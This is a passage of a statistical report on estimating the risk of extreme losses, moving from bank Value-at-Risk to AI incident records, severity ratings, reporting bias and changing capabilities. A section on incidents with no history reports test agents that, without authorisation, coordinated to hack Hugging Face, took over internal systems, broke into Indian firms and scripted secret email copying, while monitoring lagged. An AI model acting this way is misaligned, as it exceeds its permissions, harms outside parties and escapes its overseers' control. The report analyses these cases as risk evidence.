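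This is evidence that the feedback can happen, but it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed to any particular crisis. Danielsson and colleagues chose parameters that gave plausible daily returns and had not yet estimated them from data. A fund can also take on too much debt for other reasons. LTCM's managers, for example, earned higher fees and returns on each dollar by borrowing more.

### What can better statistics repair?

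Extreme-value methods mainly fix the first fault. If the window contains enough large losses, fitting a generalized Pareto curve to them will usually estimate the tail better than assuming a bell curve. But if the window contains only calm days, the fitted curve will describe only calm days well. If an analyst in the earlier example fitted an exponential tail to the worst 5% of days at a volatility of 0.5%, the curve would imply a 5.8% loss about once in two billion years. At a volatility of 2.5%, a loss that large happens on one day in 100.

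Combining extreme-value theory with a volatility estimate updated daily also partly repairs the second fault. *Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) claims that such a method would have protected banks' trading portfolios in 2008. O'Brien and Szerszen give some support for updating. They found that GARCH models, which forecast volatility from recent price movements, were the most accurate during the crisis and had no clusters of exceptions. Tran, Gilder and Joseph, in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, studied seven banks from 2001 to 2014 and found that GARCH models with heavy tails did best in the crisis.

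However, these methods respond only after prices start to move, which is too late for a bank that can't sell. They also wouldn't have helped with UBS's senior layers, because the bank had no history of large losses on them to fit. A faster response can also make the third fault worse. If every bank's VaR jumps within days, they all have to sell within days, so a model that would protect one bank might not protect any of them if they all used it. When markets calm down, they can all borrow more again.

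### Was VaR meant for crises?

Defenders of VaR say it was built for ordinary trading days. A 99% VaR is a threshold that losses should sometimes exceed, and it doesn't estimate how large those losses will be. The economist Philippe Jorion asks whether UBS's $19 billion loss on mortgage-backed securities in 2007 shows that its risk management failed. A large loss alone doesn't show this, because a well-run bank can knowingly take a risk and be unlucky.

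In 1996, the Basel Committee also warned that no VaR model would be immune to shifts in market behaviour, because all of them rely on past data. Danielsson and colleagues think that ordinary risk models may be adequate on 99.9% of trading days. The remaining 0.1%, about one day in four years, matters most for whether banks survive.

The defence is reasonable for a trading desk that uses VaR to compare today's risk with yesterday's. It doesn't excuse 16 exceptions in a quarter, which is a failure even by VaR's own standard. It also doesn't justify banks and regulators using VaR to decide how much capital to hold, because capital is meant to absorb losses in a crisis. UBS's senior layers required very little capital because they barely affected its VaR.

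### What regulators changed

In 2009, the Basel Committee required banks to hold capital against the sum of ordinary VaR and stressed VaR, which banks calculate using price changes from a year of severe market stress. In the earlier example, ordinary VaR is five times as high in the crisis as in the calm period, but the sum is only 1.7 times as high (11.6% compared with 7.0%). This reduces how much banks can expand in calm times and how much they have to sell in a crisis. But banks can only use a crisis that has already happened, and the next one may be worse or affect different assets.

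In 2016, the committee decided to replace both numbers with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, again based on a period of stress. If returns are normally distributed, this is almost the same as a 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations instead of 2.33), but the two can differ greatly when large losses are rare. Suppose a portfolio has a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million each day and otherwise breaks even. Its 99% VaR is zero, while its expected shortfall is $20 million. If the loss has never happened and the bank relies only on its records, it will estimate both as zero.

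Banks still count VaR exceptions, partly because an average of rare losses is harder to test. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* covers backtesting for individual trading desks and principles for deciding which risks banks can model.

The committee went further with operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. Under the old rules, banks could use their own statistical models to estimate the loss they would exceed in only one year in 1,000. Few had more than a decade or two of good data, so these estimates were extremely uncertain, as they were for the hypothetical insurer. A bank could choose among models that fitted its data about equally well but led to very different capital requirements.

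In 2017, the committee decided to replace this option with a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and expenses. It cited the models' complexity and the difficulty of comparing banks that used different ones. National regulators can let a bank's average losses over the previous ten years raise or lower its requirement, but the bank no longer has to extrapolate from past losses to one it has never had.

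## What does the record of AI incidents show about severity?

Banks recorded their losses every day in money, but anyone estimating how severe AI incidents can get has to rely mostly on news reports, which describe many kinds of harm and often don't measure them. The AI Incident Database collects these reports, and its newest entry at the end of July 2026 was number 1618 (Atherton, 2026).

The database counts near misses as incidents, so an analyst can't treat every entry as a loss. The OECD's incident monitor has a separate category for events that could plausibly lead to harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

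The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the database's entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents. Mylius (2025) describes the method in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A language model reads the reports on an incident and lists the harms, then in a separate step rates each kind of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The rating step uses only the list, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. The tracker began with ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy, and now has 13.

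The tracker's website has interactive charts of incidents by their highest rating in any category. These are hard to interpret as a measure of overall severity, because Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Counts for a single type of rating are easier to interpret:

| Rating | Incidents | Counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct financial harm, MIT tracker, June 2026 | 1,498 | 1,166 at rating 1, 10 at rating 5, 322 at other ratings |
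| Overall severity, older labels in the AI Incident Database | 99 | 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe, 16 unclear |
| National-security impact of self-driving incidents | 75 | 33 negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial, 0 severe |

In all three rows, the most severe class is rare or empty, but the classes don't measure the same thing. Under the older labels from the AI Incident Database, "severe" includes incidents that almost killed someone as well as incidents that did.

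The last row comes from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses national-security impact as a substitute for severity. None of the incidents is classed as "severe", although they include fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. One of the three "substantial" incidents involves allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the national-security field probably measures something other than physical harm.

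### How reliable are the ratings?

Mylius estimated from spot checks in 2025 that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points for about 20% of incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal pilot study, in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus ratings. Several language models agreed with these ratings at least as well as the reviewers had initially agreed with each other.

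That is an easy standard to meet. The comparison also favours the models because a consensus usually contains fewer errors than one person's ratings, which makes it easier to agree with. The researchers chose the ten incidents to cover different risk domains, so the sample probably included few catastrophic harms, if any. They plan a larger study.

Even a low error rate could distort the top class. If the model wrongly gave a 5 for financial harm to one in 200 of the less severe incidents, it would produce about seven false catastrophes, and the tracker has only ten incidents with that rating.

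### What the harm-concentration study measured

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 version of the tracker. It used Lorenz zonoids, which extend the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once. Economists use the Lorenz curve to show how unequally income is distributed. They sort people from poorest to richest and plot the share of total income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. The Gini index summarises the curve in one number, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of it.

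The quantities here are three ratings of each harm: direct, indirect and inferred from the incident's description. For each of ten kinds of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5, separately for the three ratings. They then calculated how unequally the incidents were spread over the five levels. They also calculated a severity score, which is higher when more incidents have high ratings:

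| Harm | Severity score (direct ratings) | Concentration index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Environmental harm has the highest concentration because nearly every incident has the same rating, 1. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had a 1 on all three ratings, or a 5 on all three, because the formula doesn't depend on the order of the levels. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident rated above 1 for direct environmental damage.

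Giudici and colleagues suggest that the categories with the highest concentration may deserve a closer look when setting priorities, but they warn that high concentration doesn't by itself mean greater severity. In these data, higher concentration generally goes with lower severity. A second concentration index in the study ranks the ten kinds of harm in exactly the reverse order of the direct severity score.

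An ordinary Gini index of losses in dollars would be more informative, but it would not describe the tail either. An exponential distribution that starts at zero and a power law with a = 1.5 both have a Gini index of 0.5. Yet about 1 in 5,200 losses is more than 100 times the average under the power law, compared with about 1 in 10⁴³ under the exponential.

### Has anyone fitted a curve to the losses?

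No one appears to have published a severity distribution fitted to AI incidents, in either deaths or money. Insurers and researchers mostly assume severities or borrow them from other data. Trout and colleagues call data on the cost of AI incidents scarce but fast-growing, and suggest extrapolating from similar incidents that did not involve AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses assumed scenarios because systematic records of insurance claims for AI agents do not yet exist, and compares the size of the assumed losses with records of other losses, such as cyber claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a US government incident database to supply the missing data.

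Assumed losses can produce precise-looking results. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) simulates yearly losses from a case of data poisoning, using inputs such as a minimum loss of $1,000, a most likely loss of $4,000 and a maximum of $8,000. It reports a "worst annual loss" of $81,589 at 95% confidence, but only after setting limits at the 10th and 90th percentiles because the simulation was unstable near its extremes. If the calculation discards everything outside those limits, losses in the full simulation would exceed $81,589 in about one year in seven. The limits make the estimate more stable, but they cut off the largest losses, which matter most for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

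*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fitted a power law to the number of news reports per AI incident, which measures attention rather than harm. It grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents and found an exponent of about 2.53. If that is the density exponent, as is usual, the tail exponent would be 1.53.

Even as a measure of attention, this tail depends heavily on how the researchers grouped reports. They required every report in a group to match every other one, and the largest group had 151 reports. That size may partly reflect the search method, which looked for at most 150 similar reports in each of two searches. When they tried a looser rule, which merged two reports if both matched a third, more than 260,000 reports ended up in a single "incident".

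### Why a 1-to-5 rating has no tail exponent

To estimate a tail exponent, an analyst needs to know how many times larger one harm is than another, but a rating shows only which is larger. Suppose 10% of incidents are rated 2 or higher, 1% are rated 3 or higher, 0.1% are rated 4 or higher, and 0.01% are rated 5. These percentages fit a power law with a = 1 if each level starts at ten times the loss of the level below, or with a = 0.5 if it starts at 100 times. They fit an exponential distribution if each level starts $1 million above the one below.

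Earthquake magnitudes avoid this problem because seismologists calculate them from measurements, and each whole step up means about 32 times as much energy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes quantifiable criteria for its severity levels. If those criteria set dollar limits for financial harm, an analyst could estimate a power-law exponent from the number of incidents in each range, but would have to assume that the losses follow a power law.

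The top rating, 5, would still cover both a loss just above its threshold and one a thousand times larger. Forecasting catastrophes requires knowing how far losses go past that threshold, but ten incidents rated 5 would show only how often they pass it.

Wang (2026) found in *ERRORQUAKE* that a coarse severity scale can obscure differences between models. Twenty-one language models each answered 10,000 factual questions, and other models rated the errors from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. An exponential distribution was the best fit for only four of the 21 models. Wang calls the other error distributions heavy-tailed, but notes that the term can't have its usual mathematical meaning on a scale with a maximum. Wang also ranked the models by how quickly errors became rarer as severity rose. When the scale was merged into five levels, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

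Wang then predicted each model's severe errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Harder questions made errors of every severity more common, and the size of that increase could not be estimated from the easy questions. These are test answers rated by other models, not real incidents, but an analyst who extrapolates from everyday uses of AI to more demanding ones could underestimate severe errors in the same way.

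### How selective reporting bends the tail

Even if we knew the exact dollar loss from every incident in the database, the sample would still be biased, because journalists are more likely to cover severe incidents than minor ones.

Let the true severities follow a power law with tail exponent a, so their density is proportional to x^(−a−1). If the chance that an event enters the database is proportional to x^b, the density of recorded events is proportional to

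x^b × x^(−a−1) = x^(−(a−b)−1)

This is a power law with a tail exponent of a − b, as long as b is smaller than a. For example, take a million events with a = 1.5 and a minimum severity of 1. The chance of recording an event is 1% at the minimum and grows with b = 0.5:

| Severity x | Chance of recording an event of size x | Events above x | Recorded events above x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |
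| 10 | 3% | 32,000 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 32% | 32 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

About 1 in 1,000 recorded events has a severity above 1,000, but the true share is 1 in 32,000, so the record overstates it about 32-fold. The recorded tail exponent is also 1 instead of 1.5, which would lead an analyst to conclude that the mean severity is infinite when it is actually 3.

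The record includes only 15 of the 32 events above 1,000, so the overestimate comes from how the analyst uses it. An analyst who estimates from usage data that a million incidents happened, and multiplies that by the share of recorded incidents above 1,000, will expect 1,000 such events instead of 32. Extending the recorded curve beyond the data also overestimates severe events. From 150 recorded events above 100, an exponent of 1 implies 0.15 events above 100,000, about five times the true expected number.

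The bias in the exponent disappears at severities where nearly all events enter the database, which in this example means above 10,000. There, the recorded curve falls with the true exponent of 1.5. An analyst could estimate the tail correctly with enough events in that range, but this example has only one.

Concealment would have the opposite effect. Companies may settle the worst cases privately, and governments may classify them. Some serious events, such as the theft of a powerful model, also cause no visible harm at first. If the chance of recording an event falls with severity, with b = −0.5, the recorded exponent is 2 and the recorded share above 1,000 is one in a million, about 1/32 of the true share. Both effects could occur in one record, for example if journalists miss minor incidents and companies hide the worst ones.

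The best evidence on how much the AI Incident Database misses comes from self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared 793 of these reports with the database's 75 self-driving incidents. Those 75 cover more years and places, so the database probably includes fewer than one in ten of the California collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 from 2019 to early 2025, so the database was also a poor guide to when collisions became more common.

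This comparison doesn't reveal b because it doesn't show what share of collisions at each level of severity appears in the database. Researchers could estimate b by checking what share of the California collisions with no injury, a minor injury and a serious injury the database includes. Most other AI harms have no mandatory record to compare with.

### One curve for fraud, crashes and arrests

The database includes deepfake scams, car crashes and wrongful arrests. To put them on one severity curve, an analyst has to measure them in the same unit. Scams can be measured in dollars lost and crashes in deaths, but the harm of a wrongful arrest is a loss of freedom. Deciding how to convert between these harms is partly a moral judgment, and changing the conversion moves whole groups of incidents up or down the curve.

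Even with a common unit, different harms can have very different tails. Suppose a record contains 900,000 crashes with a tail exponent of 3 and 100,000 frauds with an exponent of 1, both starting at a severity of 1:

| Severity x | Crashes above x | Frauds above x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

Fitting one power law to all one million incidents with the Hill estimator would give an exponent of 2.5. That curve predicts 0.03 incidents with severity above 1,000, while the record contains 100. Fitting only the incidents above 10 would mostly solve the problem, since more than 90% of them are frauds, but the curve would then describe fraud rather than AI incidents in general.

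Combining different kinds of harm can also make the record look heavy-tailed when no single kind is. If the severity of each kind follows an exponential distribution, but the average differs greatly between kinds, the combined record can look like a power law. A power law fitted to that record would then be wrong for losses far above the average for the most damaging kind.

The mix of incidents in the database depends partly on what its editors look for. Atherton reports that the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 included a concentrated set from Kosovo and a number of self-driving incidents, some of them found by working through older reports. If the editors of the hypothetical record added another million crashes from an archive, the share of incidents above 1,000 would halve without any change in the danger. News coverage also affects the mix. The AI Incident Database (2026) attributes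 the many deepfake scams among its new entries to their prominence in the news, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for about half of all incidents.

Mylius told TIME that combining such different technologies makes it very hard to see trends across the whole database. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents rose sharply after the fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018 and fell back within a year. They also found that, after adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, deepfake incidents rose in 2022 and stayed above their earlier level.

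One solution is to fit a separate curve to each kind of harm, but this leaves very little data for each. The database has only 75 self-driving incidents, most of which would not be in the tail, and Clauset and colleagues typically could not tell a power law from an exponential even with 100 tail observations. California's collision reports would provide more data. But one crash can kill only the people in or near the vehicles, so even an accurate curve for crashes would be almost no help in estimating how much damage a cyberattack could do.

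## What happens to the estimate when AI capabilities change?

Even if researchers solved these problems and knew the exact cost of every AI incident of one kind over the last five years, most of those incidents would involve models that companies have since replaced. To forecast from them, an analyst has to assume that the process is stationary, meaning that the probabilities of incidents and of different levels of damage stay the same over time. That assumption can fail in three ways. People can use the systems more, the systems can fail more or less often per use, and one failure can do more damage, for example because an assistant that used to draft payments can now send them.

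All three affect the number of severe losses to expect:

yearly rate of losses above x = uses per year × incidents per use × P(X > x)

Here is a hypothetical AI service before and after each change:

| | Tasks | Incidents | Incidents per million tasks | Share above $1 million | Losses above $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 10 million | 100 | 10 | 1% | 1 |
| Four times the use | 40 million | 400 | 10 | 1% | 4 |
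| Half the failure rate | 10 million | 50 | 5 | 1% | 0.5 |
| More damage per failure | 10 million | 100 | 10 | 5% | 5 |
| All three | 40 million | 200 | 5 | 5% | 10 |

Dividing by exposure corrects only for increased usage. If usage quadruples and nothing else changes, there are still 10 incidents per million tasks, and an analyst who knows the new usage can predict four large losses. In the last row, incidents per task have halved but large losses have risen tenfold, and an analyst could not find out why by counting incidents.

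### When severity doubles every year

Suppose incident severity follows a power law with a = 1 and a minimum severity of s, so that P(X > x) = s/x. If s is 1 in the first year and doubles every year, while the number of incidents stays the same, it averages 6.2 over the first five years and reaches 32 in the sixth. An analyst who pools the first five years will therefore estimate only about a fifth of the true chance that an incident in the sixth year exceeds any given large loss. With 100 incidents a year, the pooled record implies a 46% chance of at least one loss above 1,000 in the sixth year, but the true chance is 96%.

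A goodness-of-fit test would not reveal the problem, because the pooled losses above 16 follow an exact power law with the correct exponent. The only error is that the chance of exceeding any given large loss is too low, always by the same factor. This factor is larger for lighter tails, because doubling s multiplies the chance of a large loss by 2ᵃ. The estimate is too low by a factor of about 15 when a = 2 and 2.5 when a = 0.5.

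Sorting the incidents by year would reveal the change, since the median severity rises from 2 to 32. But this works only because losses from minor incidents grow along with losses from severe ones. Suppose instead that losses start at 1 and can't exceed 100, because the systems control nothing more valuable. Companies then give the systems more access, and the limit rises to 10,000. The median stays at about 2. Only about one incident in 100 exceeds the old limit, so in a year with 100 incidents there is a 37% chance that none do.

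### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses?

Trout and colleagues found that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, as incidents rose 3.8-fold and usage rose 19-fold. They measured incidents and usage with two indices, each an average of several series that are meant to be multiples of their own 2023 values. The incident index averages four series: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index averages Gemini users, ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and, with double weight, companies' spending on access to models.

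Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out one series at a time, and it always fell, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. The exception used only the companies' disclosures, for which most of the 2023 data are missing.

These checks can't fix errors that the series share, nor can they show what the index measures. The index mixes harms that happened with harms that companies prevented. A company that invests in detection will find more violations, which makes the decline look smaller than it is, but journalists may lose interest in routine AI failures, which would have the opposite effect. Trout and colleagues suspect that such underreporting heavily outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. If the share of incidents recorded had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, that alone would explain the whole decline.

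The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The actual improvement may be larger here too, because better detection would have raised the number of actions and reports.

Even if the 80% figure is right, total incidents still rose 3.8-fold. The expected number of catastrophes rose by the same factor, unless a smaller share of incidents is now catastrophic.

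Trout and colleagues argue that this share is probably rising instead. Besides the lawsuits over deaths, they cite a solar company that sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and research that found AI agents' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability. A few lawsuits are weak evidence about a distribution, though, and with a = 1, the extra incidents alone would make the typical largest loss 3.8 times as large. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far larger, but Trout and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations.

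Trout and his co-authors also have a stake in the subject. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which built the index, and his co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, and insurers such as QBE and Generali. Insurers benefit if companies worry about large AI losses, and AI developers benefit if their products look increasingly reliable. According to the report, its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

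### How many years of data to use

An analyst who suspects that severity is rising can drop the older incidents, as banks do when they give recent days more weight in their risk models. This leaves fewer losses to fit. The table shows the trade-off in the doubling example, with 20 incidents a year. The last column is the 95% margin of error from the tail exponent alone, for a loss of 1,600:

| Years of data | Incidents above 16 | Chance of a large loss understated by a factor of | Margin of error, up or down |
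| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 7.5-fold |
| 2 | 30 | 2.7 | 5.2-fold |
| 5 | 39 | 5.2 | 4.2-fold |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 4.2-fold |

Extending the window from five years to ten doubles the number of incidents but adds only one to the tail, because nearly all the older incidents were too small. The extra data barely reduce the noise, but they double the bias. One-year and two-year windows are about equally good here. With only five incidents a year, two or three years would be better, but no window gives a precise estimate.

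### Letting the curve change over time

Statisticians can also keep all the data and let the curve itself change. Anthony Davison and Richard Smith proposed this for extreme values in 1990, according to *Modelling non-stationarity in asymptotically independent extremes* (2022). They made the parameters of the generalized Pareto distribution depend on another quantity, called a covariate. For AI losses, the covariate z could be the year or a score for how capable the system is. A simple version keeps the shape parameter ξ constant and lets the scale β change:

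ln β(z) = b₀ + b₁z

In the doubling example, z is the year and b₁ is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The threshold can also vary with z. *Exploring climate change effects on concurrent floods and concurrent droughts* (2026) sets the threshold so that the same share of events exceeds it at every value of z.

If growth is steady, this needs little data. With ten incidents a year for five years, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the losses would narrow the yearly growth in severity to between 1.6-fold and 2.4-fold. The estimate of next year's s would typically be within a factor of two of the true value, 32. For s four years after that, the margin would be a factor of four.

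Letting ξ change is much harder. *A penalised piecewise-linear model for non-stationary extreme value analysis* (2022), a study of storm waves in the North Sea, describes this as the most problematic part and suggests that a constant ξ will often be adequate. That simplification may be wrong for AI. If agents gain access to larger systems, very large losses could become more common relative to moderate ones, and a model with a constant ξ would not capture this change.

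Another method is to estimate the trend from all the data, remove it, and fit a tail to what remains. *Analysing Extreme Rainfall via a Geometric Framework* (2026) uses this method partly because good covariates for extreme weather are hard to find. Minor AI incidents would then help estimate the trend. In the doubling example, an analyst could divide each loss by the median for its year, pool all five years, fit a tail, and scale it by a forecast of next year's median. But the method fails when only the ceiling rises, because the median doesn't change.

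With enough data, ignoring the trend can also work. *covXtreme* (2023), which describes software for analysing ocean extremes, reports that if the threshold is high enough, a model with fixed parameters is often at least as good as one whose parameters vary. This makes sense for waves, since the highest ones come mostly from the worst season, which returns every year. The same approach can fail for AI, because next year's models will have capabilities that no earlier model had. In the doubling example, raising the threshold to 16 gives a perfect fit, but the forecast is still five times too low.

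### Which measure of capability?

A covariate helps forecast losses only if it affects them and is itself predictable. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) applies both requirements to the climate indices in its model. The calendar year is perfectly predictable but doesn't cause losses. A capability score is a more plausible cause, but its future values have to be forecast.

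The best-known score is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, and it has been doubling about every four months. METR updated its measurements in a November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

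The pace may also be changing. METR spent more than two months examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. If the estimate is right, a yearly trend fitted to data up to 2025 would already underestimate the pace of improvement.

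Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such scores exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that on OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and METR accepts that its scores may not carry over to messier work.

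Estimates for losses also depend on how severity changes with capability, which nobody appears to have measured. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If the scale of losses grows with the cube root of the time horizon, it doubles every year, as in the example. If it grows in proportion to the time horizon, it also rises eightfold a year, and a pooled five-year record understates the chance of a large loss by a factor of about 35. Measuring this relationship would require knowing which model caused each incident, and that information is usually missing. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, a security company, found 59 public incidents in which AI agents did harmful things their operators had not intended. Only 12% of the disclosures, or about seven, gave the exact model and version.

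### A kind of incident with no history

More capable systems can also cause kinds of incidents that are missing from the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

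The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

There appears to be no earlier public record of hundreds of agents cooperating, without permission, to attack another company. In June 2026, an analyst could have fitted separate curves to scams, car crashes and chatbot errors, each with its own trend. None of them would have covered this event, because an analyst can only estimate a trend for a kind of loss that has recorded cases.

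Smaller events of the same kind had happened, but only inside OpenAI. Its agents began leaving messages for each other in May and took control of an internal software service in late June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. Even someone with all of OpenAI's logs would have had only about two months of data between the first message and the attack. That might have been enough to justify stopping the tests, but not to estimate how severe such incidents could become.

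More cases have come to light since. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that AI models under test had broken into Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. None of the organisations had noticed, and the agency learned of the intrusions because AI companies volunteered the information, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

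Late disclosure makes it hard to tell whether such incidents are becoming more common. The median delay in Manifold's list was 70 days. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that median, only about a third of the incidents from the most recent three months are public, so a constant rate would look like a steep fall. The true median is probably longer, because the list leaves out incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. An analyst who uses only recent data to avoid outdated incidents will rely on the least complete part of the record.

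Changes in definitions can increase the number of reported incidents. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that defines "control incidents", in which highly capable agents significantly exceed the limits of their task without anyone directing them to. If companies start looking for and reporting such incidents, the count will rise even if agents behave no worse.

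### Safeguards can improve too

Change can also make an estimate from an old record too high. If s halves each year instead of doubling, falling from 16 to 1 over five years, the pooled record overstates next year's chance of a large loss by a factor of about twelve.

Something like this happened in anaesthesia, where patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that malpractice claims also became less severe, with the share for death or permanent brain damage falling from 56% to 32%. They partly credit doctors and insurers who pooled claims data to find safer practices. They think AI could improve faster, because developers build a system, release it and learn from its failures in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars.

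In the doubling example, a safeguard that prevents 90% of incidents would offset just over three years of growth in severity. But as with workplace injuries, it might prevent mostly minor incidents, for example if it catches common chatbot errors but not agents that break into other companies.

OpenAI says it has responded to the Hugging Face attack with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. These had been switched off so that the tests could measure the models' capabilities. However, researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

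The risk can also be concentrated in a small share of use. Suppose an AI company handles a billion queries a day with its safeguards on and runs 10,000 test agents with them off. Halving the failure rate for the queries would almost exactly halve the overall rate of incidents per use, even if the test agents became ten times as likely to attack another company. To track both risks, the company would have to count incidents and use separately for the queries and the test agents.

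## What does the absence of a catastrophe so far prove?

The record of AI incidents contains no catastrophe, which is evidence too. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record proves.

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

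(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

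For events that can happen at any time, the same rule applies to years. Ten years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years. If catastrophes happened once a decade on average, a decade would still have a 37% chance of passing without one. Even this weak bound assumes that the rate stayed constant, which is doubtful for AI.

A clean record can be less reassuring when we count uses instead of years. After a clean record, the rule's upper limit is three catastrophes over the next equal amount of use. The usage index of Trout and colleagues grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, each year's use is about 3.5 times all earlier use combined. So even if the risk per use stays the same, a clean record so far is consistent with up to about ten catastrophes next year.

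A much longer record can also fail to rule out a high risk. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the upper bound on the chance of use is about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one use in the next century would be over 97%.

### Can testing prove that software is safe?

Regulators often require critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, a standard that comes from civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

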